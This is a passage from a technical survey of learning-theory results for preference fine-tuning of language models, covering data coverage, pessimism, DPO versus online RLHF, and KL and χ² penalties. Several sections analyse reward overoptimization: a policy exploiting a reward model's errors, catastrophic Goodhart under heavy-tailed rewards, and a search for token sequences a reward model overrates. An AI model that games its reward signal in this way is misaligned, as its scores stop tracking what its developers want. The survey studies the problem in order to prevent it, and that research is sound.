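where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of error. With $\delta = 1/1000$, the penalty is about 2.2 for an action seen once and 0.07 for the best action. The lucky actions drop to −1.2, the best action keeps 0.43, and the learner picks correctly.

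In the inequality above, pessimism removes the second term. If the learner uses an estimate that lies below the true reward with high probability, it can't overvalue the policy it selects, whatever that policy is. The remaining term is the amount by which the estimate undervalues the comparator, which depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. The learner's expected loss is then of order $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, up to logarithms, where $C^\star$ is the coefficient of the best policy. The same argument works for any covered comparator, even one that isn't optimal.

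Xie and colleagues extend this to general function classes and to comparators that the data only partly cover. Their bound splits the comparator's behaviour into a part close to the data, which incurs the usual statistical error, and a remainder. The remainder adds little to the bound if all the value functions that fit the data agree on it. Poor coverage therefore weakens the guarantee gradually instead of voiding it.

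### From observed rewards to preferences

With preference data, the learner never observes a reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear, $r^\star(y) = \theta^\star\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a known list of $d$ features of the response. They show that the error of the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate of $\theta^\star$ shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$ with the number of comparisons $n$, but only along directions in which the compared responses differed. In other directions the estimate can remain wrong.

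In one constructed problem with four actions, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one, while the pessimistic version's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. More data don't help the ordinary method because the sampling distribution doesn't provide the right kind of comparisons.

Pessimism must also account for the fact that comparisons never determine the absolute level of reward. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the weight on the second feature. A naive penalty penalizes both responses heavily for uncertainty about the first feature's weight, even though that weight can't affect the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a baseline feature vector, and they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

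Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear assumption. Their algorithm keeps every reward model whose likelihood is close to the best, then chooses the policy with the largest advantage over a baseline under the least favourable of those models. For a reward model $r$ and two responses, let $\Delta_r(y,y')$ be the error in the reward difference that $r$ predicts. In the notation for prompts and responses that *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses, and again leaving out the prompt, their coefficient is

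$$C = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}[\Delta_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}[\Delta_r(y,y')^2]}}\right\},$$

where $\pi$ is the comparator and $\pi'$ the baseline. It is the worst factor by which an error on the data can grow when the learner weighs the comparator against the baseline. If the baseline is the policy behind the data, the coefficient never exceeds the square root of the largest probability ratio. If the comparator equals the baseline, it is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data.

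The number of comparisons needed for a loss of $\epsilon$ grows as $C^2\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$ times a measure of the reward class's complexity. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how hard it is to infer the size of the reward gap from people's choices when one response is much better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and about 22,000 if they lie between 0 and 10, because people choose the better response almost every time when the gap is large, whatever its exact size.

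Zhan and colleagues also prove that learning from judgments of whole responses is harder than learning from judgments of individual steps. If the comparator takes each step at most $C$ times as often as the data does, it can produce an $H$-step sequence up to $C^H$ times as often. For $C = 1.1$ and 200 steps, that is about 190 million times. Their lower bound shows that per-step coverage can be insufficient at any sample size, even if the reward is a sum over steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) nevertheless gives a guarantee for learning from preferences that uses a per-step coverage coefficient, plus constants for how well preferences identify rewards. If both results hold, either the newer paper's assumptions exclude Zhan and colleagues' hard cases or those constants become very large in them.

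If a language model's state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the per-step and whole-response coverage coefficients are equal. Reaching the last step of a response means having written the rest of it, so the per-step ratio there is the ratio for the whole response. Per-step coverage is easier to achieve than whole-response coverage only if the learner can treat different prefixes as alike.

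### Why DPO needs more coverage than online RLHF

Song and colleagues use these ideas to separate offline methods such as DPO and IPO from online RLHF. By "online" they mean that training samples responses from the current policy and scores them with a reward model. Both kinds of method use the same fixed dataset of human comparisons, and the analysis assumes $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" compares two coverage conditions. Global coverage, or all-policy concentrability, requires $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy $\pi$ and response $y$. Local coverage requires a bound $C_\varepsilon$ on the same ratio only for policies within a KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The paper proves that DPO and IPO can fail without global coverage, that DPO succeeds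 with it, and that online RLHF succeeds with local coverage if its reward model has bounded outputs.

The counterexample for DPO has three responses. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ positive probability and $y_3$ zero probability, so the optimal policy also gives $y_3$ zero probability. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by the same small amount $s$ on both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Its mean squared error on the data is only $s^2$, but the policy's probabilities for those two responses are $e^{-s/\beta}$ times their optimal values, and the remaining probability goes to $y_3$. That remainder is 9.5% when $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.01$. Because the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite and $J(\pi) = -\infty$.

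IPO fails more simply. Its loss fixes only the ratio between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so $y_3$ can take up any probability they lose.

The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term, which is infinite only if the reference gives exactly zero probability to a response the policy can produce. A softmax reference never does this. If the reference gave $y_3$ a probability of one in a trillion and the other two responses were equally good, the KL penalty in the DPO example would be about 0.23. The policy would still give an almost unseen response one time in ten, which could be a serious failure.

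A second construction in the paper's appendix avoids this objection. The reference has full support but gives one response with probability only $1/n^4$. The implicit reward is too high by $n$ on that response and correct on all others, so the mean squared error on the data is $1/n^2$. For $n = 10$, the response appears on average once in 10,000 samples and the mean squared error is 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$ and true rewards between $-1$ and $1$, the policy gives this response practically always, and its forward KL from the reference is at least about 90 nats. Both constructions show that a DPO policy with low error on the data can be bad, but they don't show that training will find such a policy.

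Online RLHF gets its protection from the bounded reward model. Suppose its outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can enforce by clipping. For the exact optimum, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \hat r/\beta - \log Z$. Averaging over the policy's responses gives the KL, and Jensen's inequality says that $\log Z$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ under the reference. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta} \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

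So the data only have to cover policies inside that KL ball, and the loss is at most of order $C_\varepsilon$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error. The corresponding bound for DPO has $C_{\text{glo}}$ in place of $C_\varepsilon$. DPO's implicit reward is not naturally bounded on responses outside the data, and Song and colleagues concede that online RLHF could fail in the same way if its reward model were unbounded.

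The guarantee is finite but weak. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ball has a radius of 20 nats. It contains a policy that always gives the same response, one whose reference probability is $e^{-20}$, about 2 in a billion, so $C_\varepsilon$ is at least 485 million.

Zhu and colleagues describe the KL penalty in RLHF as a form of pessimism, which would suggest that single-policy coverage is enough for online RLHF. Song and colleagues conjecture that it isn't, because a policy with a moderate KL can still have enormous probability ratios. A small example supports their conjecture. Suppose a good response has reference probability 0.9999 and reward 0, and a bad one has probability 0.0001 and reward −1, which the reward model overestimates as +1. The data cover the good response almost perfectly, and the reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.02. Yet at $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised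 optimum gives the bad response 69% of the time. The penalty discourages rare responses, but it doesn't lower their scores in proportion to their uncertainty.

True pessimism would handle this case, but the algorithms above that provide it are hard to run on a large model. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their search over policies and reward models is computationally hard in general. (χPO, the subject of a later section, gets a pessimistic guarantee from a simple change to DPO.)

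### HyPO

Song and colleagues propose a practical method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the recorded comparisons and adds a reverse KL penalty, estimated on fresh responses from the current policy. It needs no labels for those responses and no separate reward model.

They tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human judgments of summaries, using two sizes of the open model Pythia. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs.

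| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

HyPO penalises KL directly, so its lower KL is unsurprising. The win rates are better evidence that DPO's drift was harmful. At 1.4B, the gain of about 4 points is less than twice the standard deviation between runs (roughly 2.5 points for each method), but the 6-point gain at 2.8B is clearer. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, the standard online algorithm. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better, which their theory doesn't capture. HyPO also took 4 to 5 hours per run, compared with 1 to 2 for DPO.

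The experiment did not vary or measure coverage, so it is stronger evidence for adding an online penalty than for the coverage explanation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly advises against DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

The gap between offline and online learning is larger when the online learner collects new labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study DPO in rounds, where people or another judge compare fresh responses from the policy after each update. They prove that any learner limited to comparisons of responses from the initial policy needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\epsilon$, where $C$ measures coverage. On-policy DPO needs on the order of $C\log(1/\epsilon)$, provided that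 each batch is large enough. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the factors multiplying $C$ are 10,000 and about 5. On-policy DPO needs fewer because each good update moves the sampling policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better.

### Long responses

Global coverage over all policies requires the reference policy to give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Probabilities sum to one, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ can't be smaller than the number of possible responses. In the TL;DR experiment, summaries could be up to 53 tokens long. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{249}$ sequences of that length.

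A softmax reference satisfies the assumption, since every one of those sequences has positive probability, but the resulting bound guarantees that DPO will do well only if the reward error on the data is far below $10^{-249}$. The local bound for online RLHF is nearly as weak. Suppose the reference gives some sequence a probability of $10^{-249}$. A policy that gives this sequence about 3.5% of the time, and otherwise follows the reference, stays within the 20-nat ball calculated above. Its probability ratio on the sequence is about $3.5 \times 10^{247}$, only some thirty times smaller than the smallest possible $C_{\text{glo}}$. Neither bound therefore gives a useful guarantee for a real model. The analysis is more useful for explaining why DPO is more exposed to bad extrapolation. Unlike online RLHF with bounded rewards, the DPO loss does not limit the policy's KL from the reference.

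Single-policy coverage is the most plausible of these conditions for language, but whether it holds depends on the comparator policy. The coefficient is moderate for a policy that keeps all the reference's correct answers in their original proportions, and enormous for one that always gives the same long answer. A pessimistic learner can therefore be guaranteed to do about as well as a filtered version of the reference, but the guarantee weakens as the comparator puts more weight on particular responses that the data almost never contain.

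### When generalisation replaces coverage

All these ratios treat responses as unrelated, whereas a reward model shares parameters across them. Xie and colleagues build this into their coefficient by asking only about errors that some function in the class could make. When an episode is a single response, it reduces to

$$\max_{f}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}[(f(y)-r^\star(y))^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[(f(y)-r^\star(y))^2]},$$

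where $f$ ranges over the available reward functions and $\nu$ is the distribution of interest. It never exceeds the largest probability ratio $\nu/\mu$, and it can be small even when that ratio is infinite.

Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The data contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The features change by the same amount from $y_1$ to $y_2$ as from $y_2$ to $y_3$, so if the reward is linear in the features, the reward also changes by the same amount. The paper prints reward weights of (10, 1), which would make $y_1$ the best response, but its stated conclusion requires the reverse order, (1, 10). The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10. Starting from equal probabilities and taking $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives $y_3$ about 99% of the time. Both recorded responses lose probability, as they should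 in this example.

This complicates the earlier account of likelihood displacement, because the probabilities of both recorded responses can fall either when the model has learned what a better response looks like or when probability has moved to arbitrary responses. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues found that both DPO and online RL raised the probability of the best response, which wasn't in the data. When they treated 500 responses as independent and covered only half of them, DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, whose rewards could be anything.

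Generalisation therefore replaces coverage only under fairly strong conditions. The true reward has to belong to the model's class, or lie close to it, and the comparisons have to vary in every feature that matters to the policies being considered. If no recorded answer contains an invented citation, for example, the data may give no information about how bad one is. The features also have to mean the same thing outside the data as in it. If the class allows any reward function, Zhan and colleagues' coefficient is again the square root of the largest probability ratio. Neural reward models lie between that extreme and a linear model with fixed features, and none of these papers calculates the coefficient for a real one.

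### Deterministic policies and coverage

These conditions depend on whether the data contain enough of the responses on which the policy concentrates, so a deterministic learner does not violate them by itself. Some of the theory even assumes determinism. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only deterministic optimal policies, and their pessimistic rule returns a single action.

When the policy generates its own data, however, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) points out that the set of responses in the data approaches the support of the current policy as samples accumulate. Kim, Yun and colleagues' fast rate also assumes that the features of the optimal policy's responses vary in every direction. A deterministic optimal policy would violate this assumption. It would give the same response to a prompt every time, and a learner gains no information from comparing two identical responses.

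Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, place a condition on the policies in training. They study a learner that knows the true rewards but has only $n$ prompts. One of their theorems requires every policy in the class to produce responses whose features vary by at least $\sigma$ in every direction, on average over prompts. A policy that is deterministic on every prompt has zero variance, so it fails this condition.

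A nearly deterministic policy can satisfy this condition, but only with far more prompts, because the required number grows roughly as $1/\sigma^2$. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses, which differ in one feature with values 0 and 1. Moving from a 50–50 split to 99.995% on one response cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.00005 and multiplies the number of prompts by about 25 million. Li and colleagues' main results use a weaker condition, which requires only that the directions of variation in the training prompts nearly span the features of new ones. Those directions are the same for every softmax policy in their class, however concentrated, because no response's probability reaches zero. But the constants in the resulting bounds are divided by the smallest positive variances, so they can still become enormous as the policy concentrates.

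## What a KL penalty guarantees

Theorists judge KL-penalised training in two ways. Some compare the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with $\pi^\star$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^\star] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Others leave out the penalty and ask how much true reward $\hat\pi$ earns. Doing well on the penalised objective implies only a limited result about true reward. If $J(\hat\pi)$ is within $\epsilon$ of its maximum, then for any comparator $\pi'$,

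$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^\star] \le \epsilon + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the last term is 0.46 if the comparator always gives D. It is 2.1 if the comparator always gives the 200-token response from the length calculation, and a bound of 2.1 guarantees nothing when rewards are between 0 and 1.

### Learning the penalised optimum

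The algebra behind DPO shows that $\hat\pi$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$. For small errors in the estimated rewards, this loss grows with the square of the error. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference, and the learner overrates one by 0.01, then at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives that response 52.5% of the time and loses only 0.000125. Reward errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples, so their squares shrink as $1/n$, and about $1/\epsilon$ samples can be enough to bring the loss down to $\epsilon$. Without a penalty, the usual number is about $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 100 samples with the penalty and 10,000 without it.

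*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that single-policy concentrability is enough for the fast rate. Earlier analyses either required the data to cover every policy or proved only a $1/\epsilon^2$ rate. The paper's algorithm takes responses from the reference with noisy rewards, fits a reward function, lowers it where the data leave it uncertain, and puts the result into the formula for $\pi^\star$. The number of samples it needs is about $D^2/(\beta\epsilon)$ times the logarithm of the size of the reward class. $D^2$ is based on the ratio between two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement about a response and their average squared disagreement on the data. It is the largest such ratio for each response, averaged over the responses that $\pi^\star$ gives. The paper extends the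 result to pairwise comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

Pessimism removes the need to cover every policy. The loss is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared reward error under some policy part-way between $\pi^\star$ and $\hat\pi$. That policy is unknown, so earlier proofs assumed that the data covered all the candidates. A pessimistic learner makes only underestimates, and moving from $\pi^\star$ towards $\hat\pi$ shifts probability to the responses it underestimates least. The average squared error is therefore largest at $\pi^\star$, so the data only have to cover $\pi^\star$.

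No algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage. Let $C$ be the largest ratio $\pi^\star(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. For $\beta$ below about 0.36 and small enough $\epsilon$, Zhao and colleagues construct problems on which the number of samples every algorithm needs is at least on the order of $C/(\beta\epsilon)$ times the logarithm of the class size. At $\beta = 0.1$, their theorem covers $C$ up to about 12.

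The fast rate also has a limited range. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out the rate for $S$ prompts with $A$ possible responses each, treating all of them as unrelated. Up to logarithms, the number of samples is

$$\frac{SAC}{\epsilon\,\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}},$$

so the fast rate applies only when the target loss $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. This matters for anyone who cares about true reward. To match a comparator more than 1 nat from the reference to within about $\epsilon$, the inequality at the start of this section requires $\beta$ below $\epsilon$, which brings back $1/\epsilon^2$. For language, $A$ is also astronomically large, so a useful bound has to come from a reward class that generalises across responses.

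### How far the optimum can move

At the optimum, $\pi^\star(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z$ lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$, so no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000.

Data from the reference policy therefore always cover the optimum, with a coefficient $C$ of at most 22,000. But a limit this loose still allows a lot of overoptimization. If the reference gives a certain response once in 22,000 samples, and the reward model scores that response 1 and everything else 0, the optimum gives it half the time. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons sampled from the reference contains 20,000 responses and has about a 40% chance of not including this one, in which case the score of 1 is pure extrapolation.

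The optimum's full support causes a problem when the data don't come from the reference itself. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, points out that $\pi^\star$ gives every action positive probability, so $C$ is finite only if the data distribution does too. If truncated sampling keeps D out of the dataset, $C$ is infinite even if the optimum gives D only once in 1.1 million responses. Liu's upper bounds avoid this by setting the uncovered actions aside and adding a term proportional to the optimum's probability of choosing them. That term is negligible if D is a bad response, but if D is the only good one, the optimum gives it 99.6% of the time and the term is large enough to make the bound useless.

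### Random environments

The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ also holds for whole responses written token by token, with $R$ as the highest total reward, because adding a token to a text has a predictable result. A model that calls tools or talks to users gets replies it does not control. Liu shows that the optimum's probability of a sequence of events can then exceed the reference's by an arbitrarily large factor. A random episode length alone can cause this.

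What survives is a bound on the probabilities of events. Let $H$ be the average length of an episode, with a reward of at most 1 per step. If an event has probability $p$ under the optimum, its probability under the reference is at least

$$e^{-2.75H/\beta}\,p^{\,1+6H/\beta}.$$

With a strong penalty, $\beta = 6H$, an event that happens 1% of the time under the optimum happens at least 0.006% of the time under the reference. With $\beta = 0.1H$, the bound allows an event with probability one half under the optimum to have a reference probability of only 5 in $10^{31}$. For the same event, the bound for deterministic transitions gives at least 2 in 100,000. For $\beta \ge H$, Liu proves that some power of this kind is unavoidable and can increase the number of samples a learner needs.

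Liu also gives matching upper and lower bounds on sample size for $\beta \ge 1.4H$, when the design of the dataset is fixed in advance. A penalty that strong keeps every action's probability within about a factor of two of its reference value, so the sharpest guarantee covers policies that stay close to the reference. The bounds also have large constants, and at the sample sizes in the paper's simulations they exceed the loss from keeping the reference policy.

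Song and colleagues conjectured that a KL penalty can't replace pessimism, and a negative result from Liu confirms this for observed rewards, though not yet for preferences. As in the example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, Liu's data contain many rare actions about once each, and many of these have a perfect record by luck. When the penalty is weak, a learner that uses the observed average rewards without correction gives the rare actions at least half of its probability, while the optimal policy gives them less than 1 in 6,000. The data cover the optimal policy well throughout, and a pessimistic learner's loss goes to zero as the data grow.

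### Forward KL

Penalising forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, gives a different optimum:

$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, show that a pessimistic learner reaches the $1/\epsilon$ rate here too. For unrelated responses it needs about $C^2SA/(\beta\epsilon)$ samples. Their lower bound uses a uniform reference policy, so whether the coverage factor has to be squared remains open.

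The theorem assumes that the reference gives every response positive probability, but it sets no minimum for that probability. Without this assumption, the policy could produce responses that the reference never produces. Forward KL would stay finite, and the data would contain no information about the rewards of those responses. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the policy to the reference's support.

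The formula limits falls in probability much more tightly than reverse KL does, but it barely limits rises. For rewards between 0 and 1:

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL: largest rise or fall | Forward KL: largest fall | Forward KL: largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2-fold | no fixed limit |
| 0.5 | 7.4-fold | 3-fold | no fixed limit |
| 0.1 | 22,000-fold | 11-fold | no fixed limit |
| 0.05 | 485 million-fold | 21-fold | no fixed limit |

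Forward KL preserves alternatives better than reverse KL, but it protects less well against a reward model that overrates a rare response. If A has reward 1, the other responses have reward 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, the forward-KL optimum produces A 95% of the time and D about once in 1,050 responses, compared with once in 1.1 million under reverse KL. If instead the only response with reward 1 has a reference probability of one in a trillion, the forward-KL optimum produces it about 90% of the time, while the reverse-KL optimum produces it at most about once in 45 million responses.

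### How much reward a given KL can buy

Experimenters have repeatedly found that the reward gained in training grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, a paper whose later version is by Mroueh and Nitsure, explains this as a ceiling that no algorithm can break. The argument starts from a standard inequality, which holds for any $t > 0$:

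$$t\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\right) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{t(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r])}\right].$$

Now assume that rewards under the reference are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$. The last term is then at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives

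$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The upper bound on the gain is fairly tight for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh shows that, under a mild condition, the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 100$ this is 3.6 nats, so the gain is at most $2.7\sigma$. If rewards are normally distributed, the actual gain is about $2.5\sigma$.

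The same bound also limits harm, because it limits how far reward can fall. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, it can't change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This is informative only when the KL is below 2 nats, because above that the bound exceeds the whole range of the reward. The DPO and HyPO models that Song and colleagues trained ended up 27 to 69 nats from their reference.

To explain overoptimization, Mroueh also assumes that the learned reward increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the reference. The upper bound on the gain in true reward is then a square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. This matches the rise and fall in true reward that experimenters observe, but the match comes mostly from the added assumption.

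### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The square-root law depends on its assumption about tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

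The construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Another policy can raise the average reward by at least 10 by earning more than 1,000 in 1% of its responses, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference. It can get the same gain with only 0.00015 nats by earning more than a million in one of every 100,000 responses. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 requires at least 50 nats.

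If the true reward has light tails, a policy whose KL is close to zero has almost the same true reward as the reference, so the whole gain in learned reward comes from errors in it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true reward grow without limit. They concede that real errors probably aren't independent.

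This failure does not come from a lack of support, since the reference gives the extreme responses positive probability and the policy gives them only a little more. For a heavy-tailed reward, the formula for the optimum breaks down at every $\beta$ because $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference, is infinite. The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores and low KL exist, but whether training reaches them depends on its dynamics, as Kwa and colleagues note.

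Their tests suggest that reward models of the time were not heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the scores looked close to normally distributed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. In any case, clipping the reward rules out the catastrophe, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail.

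Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. In the example above, both policies have a coverage coefficient of about 101, even though the KL of the second is almost zero, so a cap below that value would exclude both. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the reward gain when tails are moderately heavy, meaning that they fall at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. The $1/t^2$ tail is too heavy for this theorem. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did. The optimum under such a penalty can give some responses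 zero probability, as it can under the χ² penalty.

### Shifted rewards and clipped penalties

Developers estimate KL from samples, and they often clip the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ so that rare responses don't destabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective as measured and the true penalised objective. For $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

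$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)(1+2\beta\tau)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{C(\pi)}\,e_{\text{train}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\left(\left|\log\tfrac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right|-\tau\right)_+\right].$$

Here $e_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, and $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient relative to that distribution, which also accounts for any change in the prompts. The last term is the average amount that clipping removes.

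With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, $\beta = 0.1$, $\tau = 10$ and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.07, and it is the only term that more prompts shrink. If $e_{\text{train}} = 0.1$, the reward-error term is 0.22 for a policy that only filters out wrong answers ($C = 5$). For a policy that always gives the same 200-token response ($C$ of 1.4 billion), it is about 3,700 on a scale from 0 to 1.

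A low clipping threshold $\tau$ reduces noise but distorts the objective. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for the best threshold, which in this example clips about 4% of the log-ratios. They don't discuss support, but their clipped objective lacks the exact penalty's barrier at zero probability. Raising a response's probability from zero reduces the clipped penalty at a rate of at most $\beta\tau$, which a large enough difference in reward can outweigh. In the four-response example, with reward 1 for A and 0 for the rest, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 5$, the optimal policy under the clipped objective always gives A.

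### What the penalty does to support

Because of the barrier at zero, the exact optimum gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference supports, if rewards and $Z$ are finite. But with $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a response that the reference gives once in a thousand samples can drop to about once in 22 million.

A learned policy has even less protection. Its shortfall from the best penalised value is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, a reverse KL, which stays finite when $\hat\pi$ drops responses that $\pi^\star$ supports. Dropping a set with total probability $q$ under $\pi^\star$ and rescaling the rest lowers the penalised value by $-\beta\log(1-q)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy within 0.01 of the best value could have dropped responses that make up 9.5% of the optimum's probability. In the four-response example, dropping B, C and D lowers the value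 by less than 0.000005. The fast rates for reverse KL therefore give almost no information about whether a learned policy keeps rare responses. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops even one supported response.

The guarantee also depends on the reference policy staying spread out. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) fitted Gaussian reference policies to expert demonstrations for simulated robots and found that their variance collapsed in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The gradient of the penalty grows as one over that variance, so it pulled the learner hard towards the reference where the reference was least reliable, and training became slow and unstable. The effect is milder for language models, because the penalty grows only logarithmically as the reference probability falls, but it can still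 change which response the optimal policy favours. Suppose D is the only response with reward 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. With the original reference, the optimal policy gives D 99.6% of the time. If developers switch to a reference that gives D once in 1.1 million responses, the optimal policy gives D only 2% of the time.

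## What a χ² penalty guarantees, and why it can set probabilities to zero

A KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the policy can still put most of its probability on a response that is rare in the data and whose reward is overestimated. A χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself, which makes it a form of pessimism and gives guarantees about true reward that require the data to cover only one policy. But the exact optimum under this penalty can give zero probability to responses that the reference supports.

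### How reward accuracy carries over to a new policy

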